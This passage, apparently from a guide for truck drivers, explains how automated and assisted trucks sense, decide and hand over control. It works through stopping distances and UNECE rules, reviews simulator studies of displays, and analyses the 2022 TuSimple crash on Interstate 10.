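Designers must decide what a truck does when its sensors disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera and a radar each miss one stopped car in 100, and that their misses are unrelated. A truck that brakes only when both sensors detect the car will fail to brake for about two in 100. A truck that brakes when either sensor detects the car will fail to brake for one in 10,000, but it will also brake for either sensor's false alarms. Bendix's braking for stopped vehicles is closer to the first rule. It uses radar and camera data together,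 according to *Bendix Wingman Collision Mitigation Systems*, a blog post by the vendor Diesel Laptops.

A Level 4 truck has many more sensors, with cameras, radar and lidar covering much of the same area. Torc's *Innovating Safety and Efficiency* (2021), a safety report from Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary, says that multiple sensors and redundant systems make these trucks consistently reliable. Lidar is especially useful for detecting stopped vehicles because it measures an object's shape and height whether or not the object is moving. This helps distinguish a bridge above the road from a lorry stalled on it.

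The one-in-10,000 figure is still too optimistic for real roads, because misses are often related. Freezing slush can cover several sensors in the same minute, and a change in temperature can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar. Possenti and colleagues note that research has concentrated on weather, and that hardware and software faults are underrepresented in the datasets used to train fault detectors. They have released a toolkit of 94 simulated faults to help fill that gap, but it cannot be used to estimate how often each fault happens on the road.

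Fusion also makes a truck harder to supervise. Software can keep the truck driving well by giving less weight to a sensor whose readings have deteriorated, but Possenti and colleagues point out that this does not in itself identify the faulty sensor. The truck may drive smoothly through worsening spray with most of its safety margin gone, and the driver may have no way of telling.

### Faults with and without a warning

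Some faults are easy to deal with because the truck reports them. When a Bendix truck camera has trouble detecting objects, perhaps because of severe weather or a dirty windscreen, the Bendix display briefly shows a full-screen message that the camera is impaired, then a small icon until the problem clears. Truck makers' displays use different symbols. A driver who was watching the road during the message will see only the icon, so it is worth learning to recognize it before setting off.

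Most of the evidence on unreported faults comes from passenger cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), an assisted driving system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update to its detection of poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes.

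Nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million cars do not give a failure rate, and NHTSA suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The investigation is still open, and a truck with radar might not fail in the same way. Even so, these crashes show that a driver can't treat the absence of a warning as proof that the sensors are working. NHTSA wrote in a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves.

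On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with the car's driver-assistance system on. Investigators have not confirmed that it was on, so the crash is not yet good evidence of what the cameras detected.

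### How far ahead is far enough

A sensor's range has to be judged against the distance the truck needs to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the truck's speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration under braking. At 29 m/s with a machine delay of half a second, the truck travels 14.5 metres before it starts to slow. If it then brakes at 4.5 m/s², it needs another 93 metres to stop, for a total of about 108 metres. At 2.5 m/s², the total is about 183 metres.

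Both braking rates are assumptions, the first for a dry road and the second for a wet one. The US braking standard for vehicles with air brakes, FMVSS 121, supports the first. It requires most new heavy tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet (76 metres) when loaded, an average deceleration of about 4.7 m/s². The test uses new trucks on a dry surface, so it can't confirm the wet-road rate. Grip on wet roads varies with the surface, the tyres and the load, and ice can reduce it much further.

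The table compares these stopping distances with the radar ranges that two manufacturers give and with the three fog densities simulated in FogDrive. A brochure from Detroit (2021) gives the range for version 4.0 of its system. Negative numbers show how far the detection distance falls short of the stopping distance.

| Limit on detection | Distance | Margin at 4.5 m/s² | Margin at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
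| Visibility in dense fog | 50 m | −58 m | −133 m |
| Visibility in moderate fog | 100 m | −8 m | −83 m |
| Bendix radar | 152 m | +44 m | −31 m |
| Visibility in light fog | 165 m | +57 m | −18 m |
| Detroit 4.0 radar | 251 m | +143 m | +68 m |

Rain reduces the margin because the truck needs more road to stop and its sensors may detect less of the road ahead. If a truck with the 152-metre radar began responding to an obstacle at the limit of that range, it would stop in time on the dry road but hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h on the wet one.

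Even these margins are optimistic, because they assume that the system recognises an obstacle as soon as it comes into range. It may need several readings to be sure, and the radar's maximum range is a poor guide to how far away it can detect a motorcycle or a strip of tyre. On the wet road, the truck would cover Detroit's 68 spare metres in 2.4 seconds at this speed. If a person has to notice the obstacle and brake instead, each second of delay uses up another 29 metres.

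The same formula shows that Bendix's three-second alert for a stationary object comes too late for a truck to stop from 65 mph. The truck travels 87 metres in three seconds, and braking alone takes 93 metres on the dry road. Even if the brakes took effect the instant the alert sounded, the truck would hit the object at about 27 km/h on the dry road and more than 70 km/h on the wet road. A driver might steer around the object, but one who relies on the alert to notice stopped traffic will notice it too late to stop.

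The driver's best response to poor visibility is to slow down. With 50 metres of visibility and the wet-road braking rate, the formula gives a top speed of about 53 km/h, even with the machine's half-second delay. Bendix tells drivers not to use cruise control at all in fog, heavy rain or snow.

### What a driver needs to know

Drivers need to know which sensor each function depends on, so they can tell what a dirty lens or a missing lane line will affect. They also need to know how their own version of the system handles stopped vehicles, pedestrians and debris. They do not need to know the laser wavelengths, the calibration methods or how much weight the software gives each sensor.

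Bendix tells drivers to inspect the radar and its bracket regularly and to clear off mud, snow and ice. It advises against fitting deer guards, which can obstruct the radar. After any damage to the bumper or radar, the driver should leave cruise control off until a technician has repaired the damage and realigned the radar, even if no warning light comes on.

Drivers should also ask the manufacturer which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, because only the driver can notice that the sensors are failing in those conditions. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the same information.

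## How the system decides, and how its driving looks from the cab

After the sensors detect an object, the software has to work out what it is, what it will do next and how the truck should respond. Any of these steps can go wrong even when every sensor is working perfectly. The driver can watch the truck's speed, lane position and indicators, but not the calculations behind them.

*Inside the Cab of an Autonomous Truck* (Park, 2020) describes how Jon Rainwater, a driver and instructor on Waymo's truck tests, kept predicting the truck's next move from what he could see. He compared his predictions with what the technician beside him read off the screen. A mismatch could mean an error or a sound decision that he would not have made himself.

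### From a detected object to a turn of the wheel

Suppose a truck is doing 90 km/h in the right-hand lane as a car comes down a ramp to join the motorway. The software first has to detect the car, measure its position and speed, and place it on the digital map. The truck will stay at 90 km/h if the software misses the car, but also if it detects the car and correctly calculates that it will merge behind the truck. The driver can tell whether the software has detected the car only by seeing what happens next, or by asking a technician whether the car is on the screen.

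The software also has to classify the object. Some mistakes are harmless, such as taking a van for a bus, an example from *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024). Taking a pedestrian for a post is serious, because the software may not allow for the pedestrian stepping into the road. From the cab, a classification mistake looks like a response that doesn't fit the object. The truck may brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, or pass a person at the roadside without slowing or moving over.

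The software then predicts where everything around the truck will be over the next few seconds. The car on the ramp might speed up and merge ahead of the truck, or slow down and merge behind it. If the software predicts wrongly, the truck drives smoothly at first, then brakes sharply when the car does the opposite. A late, abrupt correction for a car that was in plain view suggests a bad prediction, although late detection can look the same.

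The software then chooses a path. For a vehicle joining from a ramp, Torc lists three options: slow down and let it in, change lanes if there is a big enough gap, or do some of both. The driver can often spot a poor plan early, because the indicator comes on before the truck moves. The indicator may flash for a gap that is too short for the trailer, or the truck may start to move over, go back and start again.

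Finally, the software turns the path into steering, braking and engine commands. These have to suit the load and the road surface, so a plan that works for an empty truck can fail with a full one. When the truck executes a good plan badly, it may weave in a crosswind, run wide on a bend or approach the right stopping point too fast. A gentle drift is easy to miss. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues) found that drivers' response times to unannounced steering failures depended on how severe the failure was, though the experiment did not involve trucks.

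Before taking the wheel, a driver doesn't need to know which step failed. Knowing this matters more afterwards, when engineers want to find out what went wrong and the driver wants to know where it might happen again.

### Rules and learned behaviour

Programmers can write a rule, such as "stay two seconds behind the vehicle ahead", or train a model on many examples of driving until it produces similar behaviour without a written rule for each situation. A truck can use both methods. Chuck Price, then chief product officer of TuSimple, told Park that his company's software had to follow "very explicit rules" in some cases and relied on statistical observation in others.

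A supervisor who knows a rule and what the software has detected can predict how the system will apply that rule. The simulated car in He, Kanaan and Donmez's *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* always aimed for a two-second gap and never braked harder than about 2.9 m/s². Anyone who knew the braking limit could work out that the car might not cope if a vehicle close ahead made an emergency stop. But a planner with hundreds of rules is much harder to predict, because the driver cannot know which rule will apply when several conflict.

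Rules can also produce stiff driving. Price gave the example of a ramp, where traffic already on the motorway is legally supposed to hold its speed and leave the joining driver to fit in. He said a truck that always did so would be impolite, because people in both lanes expect some give and take. A learned model may handle merging more like an experienced driver, which makes it easier to predict in ordinary traffic.

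That familiarity can mislead a supervisor. The model's behaviour depends on how closely a scene resembles its training examples, and the driver can't tell which similarities matter. Two lane closures may look alike from the cab, but the software could treat one very differently because of an oddly parked sign trailer. A simple rule tends to fail the same way whenever the same conditions return, so the driver can learn from the failure. What a driver learns from a learned model's failure may not apply even to a scene that looks identical. Rules have less of an advantage if they rely on learned perception software, because even a predictable rule will give a surprising result when its input is wrong.

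### Keeping a lane or making a plan

An assisted truck mostly stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. *Behind the wheel of an Inceptio autonomous truck* (James, 2024), which relies heavily on Inceptio's own claims, follows one driver, Shuangying Li, on an 896-kilometre run from Shanghai to Jinan. The system was on for 97.71% of the distance. The remaining 20 kilometres or so included many of the decisions. Li drove out of the depot, merged onto the expressway, took control for part of the Yangtze crossing and left the expressway at the end, though the system handled one complex interchange between two expressways.

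A truck like this typically errs by failing to act when it should. A Level 4 planner merges, changes lanes and stops by itself, so it can also do something it shouldn't, and the driver has to judge a manoeuvre that has already begun. It can also surprise the driver in more ways while behaving correctly. Torc's 2021 plans for handling faults included continuing at reduced speed, leaving at the next exit and, if the truck could not get out of its lane, stopping there. For the first few seconds, a deliberate stop of this kind feels the same as braking for no reason.

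### Four situations on the motorway

When a car is joining from a ramp, a skilled driver spots it well before the ramp meets the motorway, and eases off or moves left early enough for the other driver to see what the truck is doing. An assisted truck may do nothing until the car is in its lane, then brake to restore the gap. A Level 4 truck may plan for the merge but act later than the driver would. The best cue is the car's angle from the cab. If the car slides forwards or backwards across the side window, the two vehicles will probably pass clear of each other, even if the truck holds its speed. If the car stays at the same angle and keeps getting bigger, they are on a collision course.

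When a lane is closed for roadworks, a skilled driver moves over soon after the first sign, while the gaps in the next lane are still wide. An assisted truck may follow the old lane markings. A Level 4 truck may not react until its sensors detect the cones, so a late merge isn't necessarily a failure. The truck is driving safely if it slows down, indicates and follows the cones, but it is failing if it follows the old markings.

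When a vehicle is stopped on the hard shoulder, a skilled driver moves over a lane, or slows down if that lane is full. The first clue is often how other traffic behaves. In a car simulator study by He and colleagues, drivers approached a stranded lorry and two police cars. Vehicles in the right lane braked and pulled left, and the gaps further ahead closed up. The first clue came an average of 13 seconds before the car directly in front braked, which is when an assisted system might first respond.

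A Level 4 truck may do more than the driver would. Park's example is changing lanes to avoid a vehicle on the shoulder, a disagreement that Waymo's technicians would flag for engineers to review overnight. If the truck stays in its lane, the driver can judge its behavior by the space between it and the stopped vehicle. A steady space may be safe even if it is tighter than the driver likes. The system is failing if the space shrinks, or if the truck carries on unchanged when someone steps out towards the lane.

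A car about to cut in also gives early signs. In another of He and colleagues' scenarios, a car in the right lane was closing on a slow lorry, suggesting that it would pull out. Its indicator came on about ten seconds later. Rainwater described a car coming up fast from behind that might cut across the truck to reach an exit. Rainwater would hold the wheel lightly and keep his foot over the brake. His instinct might be to slow down, but the test was meant to show what the system did.

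The system may wait until the car crosses the line. The stopping-distance formula, with the closing speed Δv in place of the truck's own speed, gives the gap the truck uses up before matching the car's speed:

gap used = Δv × t + Δv²/2a

Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead and holds its speed, the delay t is half a second, and the braking rate a is the simulated car's limit of 2.9 m/s². If the car is 5 m/s slower than the truck, the truck uses up about 7 metres of the gap while braking to match its speed. If the car is 10 m/s slower, the truck needs about 22 metres and hits it. If the car is faster than the truck, the gap reopens without any braking, so the truck may be right to do nothing. When a slower car cuts in, the driver should feel the truck slow almost at once, and how long to wait for that depends on the time budget.

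### Why a clean record proves little about rare events

Suppose a driver has supervised a truck through four lane closures with conflicting lane markings, and the system handled all of them. If the system fails at each closure with probability p, and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of seeing n closures without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the system fails | No failure in 4 closures | No failure in 20 | No failure in 300 |
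|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 41% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 20 | 81% | 36% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 82% | 5% |

A system that fails at one closure in five would be terrible, yet it is quite likely to handle four in a row correctly. A driver would have to see about 300 closures handled without a failure before a failure rate of one in 100 looked unlikely. The 300 million kilometres that Inceptio claims are useful evidence about ordinary motorway driving, but without a count of the closures its trucks met, a driver can learn little from them about how the trucks handle closures.

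The table also overstates how much a driver can learn from experience, because real encounters are often related. Passing the same roadworks every night for two weeks is closer to one test than to fourteen. A driver's experience may also leave out the hard cases. Price said that TuSimple generally stopped testing when people were driving badly around the truck. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the crew never saw how the software would have handled those situations.

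### When the software changes

Drivers expect the software to behave like the version they have supervised. Suppose the old version slowed down for cars joining from a ramp, and the new one usually changes lanes instead. A driver who hasn't heard about the update may mistake the move left for an error and steer back towards the joining car.

An update that removes a response can be worse, because the truck does nothing that would alert the driver. For example, engineers might stop a truck from braking needlessly under bridges by making it wait for stronger evidence of an obstacle. The ride would improve and the driver might trust the truck more, but it could brake later for a lorry that really was blocking the road. A hundred good stops with the old version would then be weaker evidence that the next stop will be good.

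Park reports that at Waymo in 2020, engineers and drivers went over the previous day's disagreements together, and the driver heard about any programming changes before setting off. Torc said in 2021 that it would release new software only after validating it in simulation and on public roads. Neither the briefing nor the validation alone establishes that the driver knows how the truck will now behave. Telling a driver that the truck "now changes lanes where it used to slow down" would help far more than giving a version number.

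Both companies were describing professional test crews. A driver who picks up an assisted truck from a fleet yard may get no briefing, so it would help to ask what has changed since the last trip.

### Displays that show what the truck intends

Torc chose to show its safety drivers only the system's status (unavailable, not engaged or engaged), with a sound when the system switched on or off. Details of malfunctions went to the second crew member's screen to avoid distracting the driver. A driver working alone has no colleague to monitor those details. Several research groups have tried showing the system's detections and plans on the windscreen instead, but their takeover experiments used cars, not trucks.

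Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulated car with assisted driving and staged six failures without warning, including one at roadworks. Some drivers had no extra display. Others saw boxes around the objects the system had detected, a green line showing its planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the green line ran straight through it.

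The boxes improved drivers' ratings of their own awareness, and the planned path increased their trust. Showing both raised trust by 21 points compared with no display, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings right after the system had failed. But the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over in time. Overall, they did so in about 85% of cases.

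Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays may help indirectly, because drivers who felt more aware were more likely to take over in time. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit; the researchers estimated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting one. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered, so the experiment could not show whether the manoeuvre would have worked.

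He and colleagues found that the wrong information can make supervision worse. Each of the 48 car drivers in their study had one of three displays. The basic one showed only that the system was on. The second also showed how hard a stop the system could handle, and issued a takeover request when the system could not handle a situation. The third added a diagram of the surrounding traffic.

Drivers with the second display trusted the system more than those with the basic one, but looked at the early clues later and for less time. None of them acted before the trouble began. When they had to intervene, they kept a longer minimum gap than drivers with the basic display, perhaps because the takeover request prompted them. That request never failed in the experiment, but on a real road a driver who waits for it could wait too long. With the traffic diagram, the odds that a driver would act or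 prepare early were 2.6 times those with the basic display, and the gaps in critical situations were the longest of any display.

The most encouraging result comes from *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022), a simulator study of 52 people in a car with assisted driving. When the system malfunctioned, those with a windscreen display took over faster and crashed less often, though many people crashed with or without it. Those with the display also trusted the system more. Wang and colleagues report that drivers with a windscreen display also responded better to unannounced failures in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, an experiment by Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023).

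Many other studies instead measured how people felt about a display. In *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving*, an online video experiment, people reported less stress with one such display. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, found that people rated displays of predicted traffic movements worst. The researchers also saw signs that people generally trusted automated vehicles too much. The 39 people in Omeiza and colleagues' simulator were passengers who could not take control, and they grew more anxious when spoken explanations revealed more of the system's errors. That anxiety is a drawback in a taxi, but a safety driver needs to know about the errors.

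More trust can weaken supervision. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more gave less attention to monitoring. Petersen, Robert and colleagues found in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) that better awareness of the situation increased drivers' trust and helped them do better at a second task. Doing better at a second task is a benefit at Level 3, but not for someone who has to watch the road.

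An experiment by Helldin and colleagues shows why trust is a poor way to judge a display for supervisors. They used simple bars to show how uncertain the system was. Drivers who saw the bars trusted the automation less but took control sooner, according to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026).

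## Operating limits and modes

A truck's software can detect only some of the truck's operating limits. It enforces some of these by slowing the truck or preventing the self-driving system from engaging. For others, the display warns the driver, who has to respond. The truck can exceed the limits its software can't detect without any warning, so the driver has to recognise them unaided.

Two United Nations regulations set out much of this division for trucks as well as cars. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assisted driving, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane on motorways. Both come from UNECE, the UN commission that writes vehicle standards for Europe, Japan and many other countries. UNECE amends them periodically, so a new truck may have to meet a later version. The United States and China have not joined the underlying agreement,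 so the regulations do not bind Kodiak in Texas or Inceptio in China. Drivers there can still use them to decide what to ask about a truck.

### Limits the truck enforces

A speed limit is easy to enforce because the truck can measure its speed. A Level 3 system approved for 90 km/h must detect objects at least 75 metres ahead, which is the stopping distance with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s². A truck cannot brake that hard on a slippery road, so the system has to lower its top speed there. At the 2.5 m/s² assumed earlier for a wet road, a truck with 75 metres of detection would have to slow to about 65 km/h. A driver who knows this won't mistake the slowdown for a fault and press the accelerator.

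An assisted truck must also be able to slow down for bends. The maker declares the maximum sideways acceleration at which the truck will hold its lane, which UNECE caps at 2.5 m/s² for trucks over 3.5 tonnes, compared with the usual 3 m/s² for cars. At 80 km/h, a truck reaches 2.5 m/s² on a bend with a radius of about 200 metres.

Other enforced limits concern the driver and the road. Neither kind of system may engage unless the driver is seated with the belt fastened. A Level 3 system may engage only on a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. If the driver then unbuckles, or leaves the seat for more than a second, the truck issues a takeover request.

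### Limits it announces

At Level 3, when the planned route leaves the motorway, the system must request a takeover early enough for the truck to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For unplanned events, the system makes the request when it detects the problem. UNECE's examples include roadworks, missing lane markings, bad weather and a load falling from a truck.

The duty is weaker for assisted driving. The system must "aim to" detect its limits, a phrase UNECE uses for things a system cannot always do. When it detects that it has crossed a limit, it must stop assisting and notify the driver immediately. When it detects a limit ahead, it must notify the driver with "appropriate lead time", but UNECE does not specify how many seconds that is.

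Two trucks with approved assisted driving systems can treat the same roadworks quite differently. Makers seeking approval fill in a form listing events such as toll stations, lanes that end and long-term construction zones. For each event, they state whether it is a limit of the system, and whether the system will fail to respond, respond once it detects the event, or warn the driver early. Makers must give drivers free information about the system's limits, and it is worth checking what this says about construction zones.

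A system can still fail at something it is declared able to do. UNECE counts a system as having an ability if it behaves correctly in at least 90% of the relevant tests.

### Limits the driver must recognise alone

UNECE also lets makers declare limits that an assisted driving system cannot detect, if they convince the approval authority that the truck remains safe. Its guidance on possible limits mentions grip, road geometry, fog and rain, but not crosswind or cargo, which a truck driver also has to think about.

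A tall load lowers the speed at which a truck tips over in a bend. For a perfectly rigid truck, the sideways acceleration that tips it is

a = g × w/h

A rigid truck tips when its sideways acceleration reaches gw/h, where g is 9.8 m/s², w is half the distance between the left and right wheels, and h is the height of the centre of gravity. If w is 1 metre and h is 2 metres, the truck tips at 4.9 m/s². If the cargo raises h to 2.5 metres, it tips at 3.9 m/s². Real trucks tip sooner, because the tyres and suspension let the load lean outwards and because liquid in a half-full tank surges to the outside of the bend. Sensors in the suspension can weigh the cargo, but they can't measure how high it is stacked or how well it is tied down, which a driver who watched the loading may know.

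A 5% downhill gradient reduces the truck's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². This lengthens the earlier stopping distances from 29 m/s (65 mph) from 108 to 119 metres on the dry road, and from 183 to 224 metres on the wet one. Long descents also heat the brakes. To hold a 40-tonne truck at 60 km/h on this slope, braking, air resistance and rolling resistance must together absorb about 330 kilowatts, roughly the full output of a typical truck engine. If the wheel brakes absorb too much of this energy, they overheat and lose force. When the system holds the set speed precisely, the driver may not notice the overheating until the brakes begin to fade, so the driver should choose a lower speed before the descent.

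Wind affects the truck most when the trailer is empty. A gust pushes just as hard on an empty trailer as on a full one, but the whole truck may weigh 15 tonnes instead of 40. The force grows with the square of the wind speed, so a 90 km/h gust pushes more than twice as hard as a 60 km/h one. The system steers against the wind, and a driver with a light grip may not feel how much it is correcting. Flags, trees and other trailers ahead are better clues to the wind's strength, especially before a bridge or the end of a sheltered cutting.

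### What is active now, and what has just stopped

When the truck reaches an operating limit, often in the middle of a trip, what it is doing changes. Mode awareness means keeping track of those changes. At any moment the driver needs to know who is steering, who is controlling the speed and who is watching the road.

An assisted driving system that is on can be either active, meaning that it is helping to drive, or in stand-by, meaning that it is not steering or controlling speed. A system in stand-by may be ready to start, or something may be preventing it from starting. Separate features can also be in different modes, so lane changes may be unavailable while lane keeping still works. The whole system must be off after every ordinary engine start, even if the driver had it on before a fuel stop.

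The signal that an automated system has switched off can be slight. At Level 3, the light that showed the system was active may simply go out. The truck must also make a sound, unless the system switched off after an audible takeover request.

When a driver-assistance system reaches a limit and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking, a car must specifically warn the driver that the system has reached its limit. For heavy vehicles, UNECE accepts an ordinary lane-departure warning instead. A truck driver may therefore hear the same alert that follows careless manual steering, and not realise that the system can no longer hold the lane.

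Before the driver can engage an assisted driving system, the driver must be belted in and the truck must be able to monitor the driver's attention. The truck's other safety systems must work, and it must not have detected a fault or a crossed limit. A Level 3 system also needs a working data recorder, suitable road and weather conditions, and a driver who is available to take over. Its self-check must give a positive result, which is a stricter test than finding no fault because a computer that has not started properly may not report one.

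### What each control cancels

The same hand or foot movement can have different effects at different levels of automation. The table shows the minimum requirements in the two regulations, and a particular truck may cancel more than they require.

| Driver's action | Assisted driving (Level 2) | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed control stops until the driver restarts it. Steering may continue. | With hands on the wheel, the whole system switches off. Otherwise it keeps steering and issues a takeover request. |
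| Accelerates harder than the system | The driver controls the speed, and the system resumes afterwards. Steering may continue. | Where the truck lets the pedal override the system, the effect is the same as for braking. |
| Turns the wheel | The driver steers. Speed control may continue. | With hands on the wheel and enough force, the whole system switches off. |
| Presses the off-button | The whole system switches off. | The whole system switches off, once the truck has ensured that the driver is steering. |

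Neither system may switch to plain cruise control when the driver turns it off. Two further rules for Level 3 systems could surprise a driver. Using the indicator triggers a takeover request, and the truck may weaken or ignore any driver input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision.

Partial overrides are easy to misread because when the driver steers by hand, nothing in the feel of the wheel shows that the system is still controlling the speed. For example, a driver who has been following a slow lorry might steer onto an exit ramp. With the lorry no longer ahead, the system may accelerate to its set speed of 80 km/h just as the ramp begins to curve. On a bend with a 100-metre radius, that speed produces a sideways acceleration of 4.9 m/s², enough to tip the truck with the tall load. At 50 km/h it would be 1.9 m/s².

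In an assisted truck, speed control resumes when the driver lifts off the accelerator, but not when the driver lifts off the brake. A driver who brakes briefly for a car cutting in, then releases the pedal, may therefore believe that the truck is keeping its distance again when only emergency braking remains active. Checking the status display after every override would catch this mistake.

### Three displays in a truck simulator

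In *Takeover Requests in Highly Automated Truck Driving*, Munich researchers Richardson, Flohr and Michel (2018) tested how much information a display should give truck drivers about an approaching change of mode. They put 32 participants in a moving simulator of a Level 3 truck and analysed the results of 30, because simulation errors spoiled the other two sets of data. The drivers had held their truck licences for an average of about 25 years. MAN, a truck maker, funded the study and employed one of the three researchers.

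Participants read an article on a tablet while the truck drove at up to 80 km/h. A light bar under the windscreen was turquoise when the system was on and red when the driver had to take over. Each participant made three drives, one with each version of the takeover message, and every drive included four takeovers. Drivers got 60 seconds' warning before the takeovers for roadworks and the end of the motorway, during which the bar turned orange, and ten seconds' warning before those for missing lane markings and a false alarm.

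The researchers asked how useful each version was and how hard each situation had been to control. On the control scale, ratings from 1 to 3 meant "harmless" and ratings from 7 to 9 meant "dangerous".

| Message | Usefulness (−2 to +2) | Difficulty of control (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| "Please take over" | 1.12 | 2.48 |
| "Please take over in 10 s" | 1.45 | 2.02 |
| "Please take over in 220 m" | 1.30 | 1.96 |

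Drivers preferred having the extra information, but which form they liked best is less clear. The countdown in seconds scored highest for usefulness, while in interviews drivers favoured the distance. At 80 km/h, the two messages mean almost the same thing.

These ratings can't show that any display made the truck safer. Richardson and colleagues did not record takeover times. Every hazard came with a takeover request, so no driver had to notice a hazard the system had missed. Most drivers took over as soon as the request appeared, however much time remained, which suggests they made little use of the countdown.

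Drivers made steering errors in 20 of the 360 takeovers, regardless of the display. Eleven of these errors happened at the roadworks, where seven drivers crossed the yellow lines and four hit the guardrail. That is 12% of the roadworks takeovers, despite a full minute's warning. The other takeovers only required driving straight on. Participants complained that the simulator's steering was vague, so the error rate in a real truck could be lower. Still, all three displays had announced the limit clearly, and some drivers made steering errors when they took over.

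### The TuSimple crash

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple test truck was travelling at 65 mph on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer aboard. The automated driving system had disengaged a few minutes earlier, and the two tried to switch it back on before its computer had been initialised. The steering wheel turned left, and the truck cut across a lane and the shoulder. The safety driver took the wheel and steered back, but the front left of the truck hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt, and the company reported only a scuffed tyre and a damaged radar.

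The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) used an internal company report to explain the turn. Someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system before engaging it, and the truck carried out a two-and-a-half-minute-old left-turn command that the system should have erased. At 65 mph, a truck travels more than four kilometres in that time, so the command was meant for a different stretch of road.

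TuSimple blamed human error. In its report to NHTSA, reproduced in the blog post *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), it called the event "a failed attempt to engage the system". It argued that it didn't have to report the crash because the automated driving system had not been in operation at any point in the 30 seconds before contact. By that reasoning, the truck counted as being in manual mode even though its computer was turning the wheel. The two people in the cab were trying to start automated driving and could hardly have known that only part of it had started.

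Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that putting all the blame on people was misleading. They said a safety driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, and a truck should not act on commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old or be able to turn so sharply at 65 mph. Any one of these safeguards could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

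One of the researchers, Phil Koopman, added in the blog post that people never follow procedures perfectly, and asked whether the crew had a two-person checklist. He suspected a "moral crumple zone", in which the person closest to a machine takes the blame for its failure. He thought the driver had reacted as fast as anyone realistically could. Even at 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a truck moves the width of a US lane, about 3.7 metres, in 1.7 seconds. Koopman thought only luck had kept the truck from hitting a pickup travelling in the next lane.

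People familiar with the matter told the Journal that TuSimple's safety drivers had previously complained that turning the wheel did not always switch the system off, and that managers had dismissed their concerns. A spokesman said the company sought such reports. Koopman wondered whether the fault had contributed to this crash, but noted that nobody had independently investigated the complaints.

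After the crash, TuSimple grounded its fleet and added what it called "new automated system checks" (Heavy Duty Trucking, *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident*, 2022). These included an interlock that stops anyone from engaging the system unless its computer is fully working. In August, the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, called the cause a "correctable flaw" and took responsibility as head of the company, but still attributed the crash to human error (FreightWaves, *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*).

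FMCSA had opened a safety investigation by late May. TuSimple (2023) announced the following March that the agency had closed it without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened an investigation. The announcement gives no findings about the cause, so the lack of penalties does not show who was to blame. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that the company had by then acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible.

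That shared conclusion fits the known facts better than "human error" does. The crew skipped a step, but the interlock showed that the truck could check for that step itself. In TuSimple's defence, companies test prototypes partly to find flaws like this one, and they have to rely on procedures until engineers fix them. But before steering at motorway speed, a truck should at least check that its main computer has started.

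### What to build in and what to teach

The crash suggests that the truck should check any condition that it can check reliably and the driver can't see from the seat, such as an uninitialised computer, an outdated command or a misaligned radar. The case for this is stronger when the failure would take effect before a person could respond. The crash also suggests that training should concentrate on conditions the driver can judge and the truck can't, such as a tall load or an exposed bridge.

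Roadworks belong in both groups because the truck may or may not detect the cones. It should enforce or announce the limit when it does, and the driver should expect it to miss some roadworks.

New rules give makers more of the responsibility. In June 2026, the UNECE forum that sets vehicle standards approved a regulation for automated driving systems that is based on safety cases (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers heavy trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation will count as adopted six months after 30 July unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object (United Nations, 2026). Makers will have to give users clear guidance on how the system works and where its limits lie. The motoring federation FIA welcomes that guidance in *First UN Global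 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

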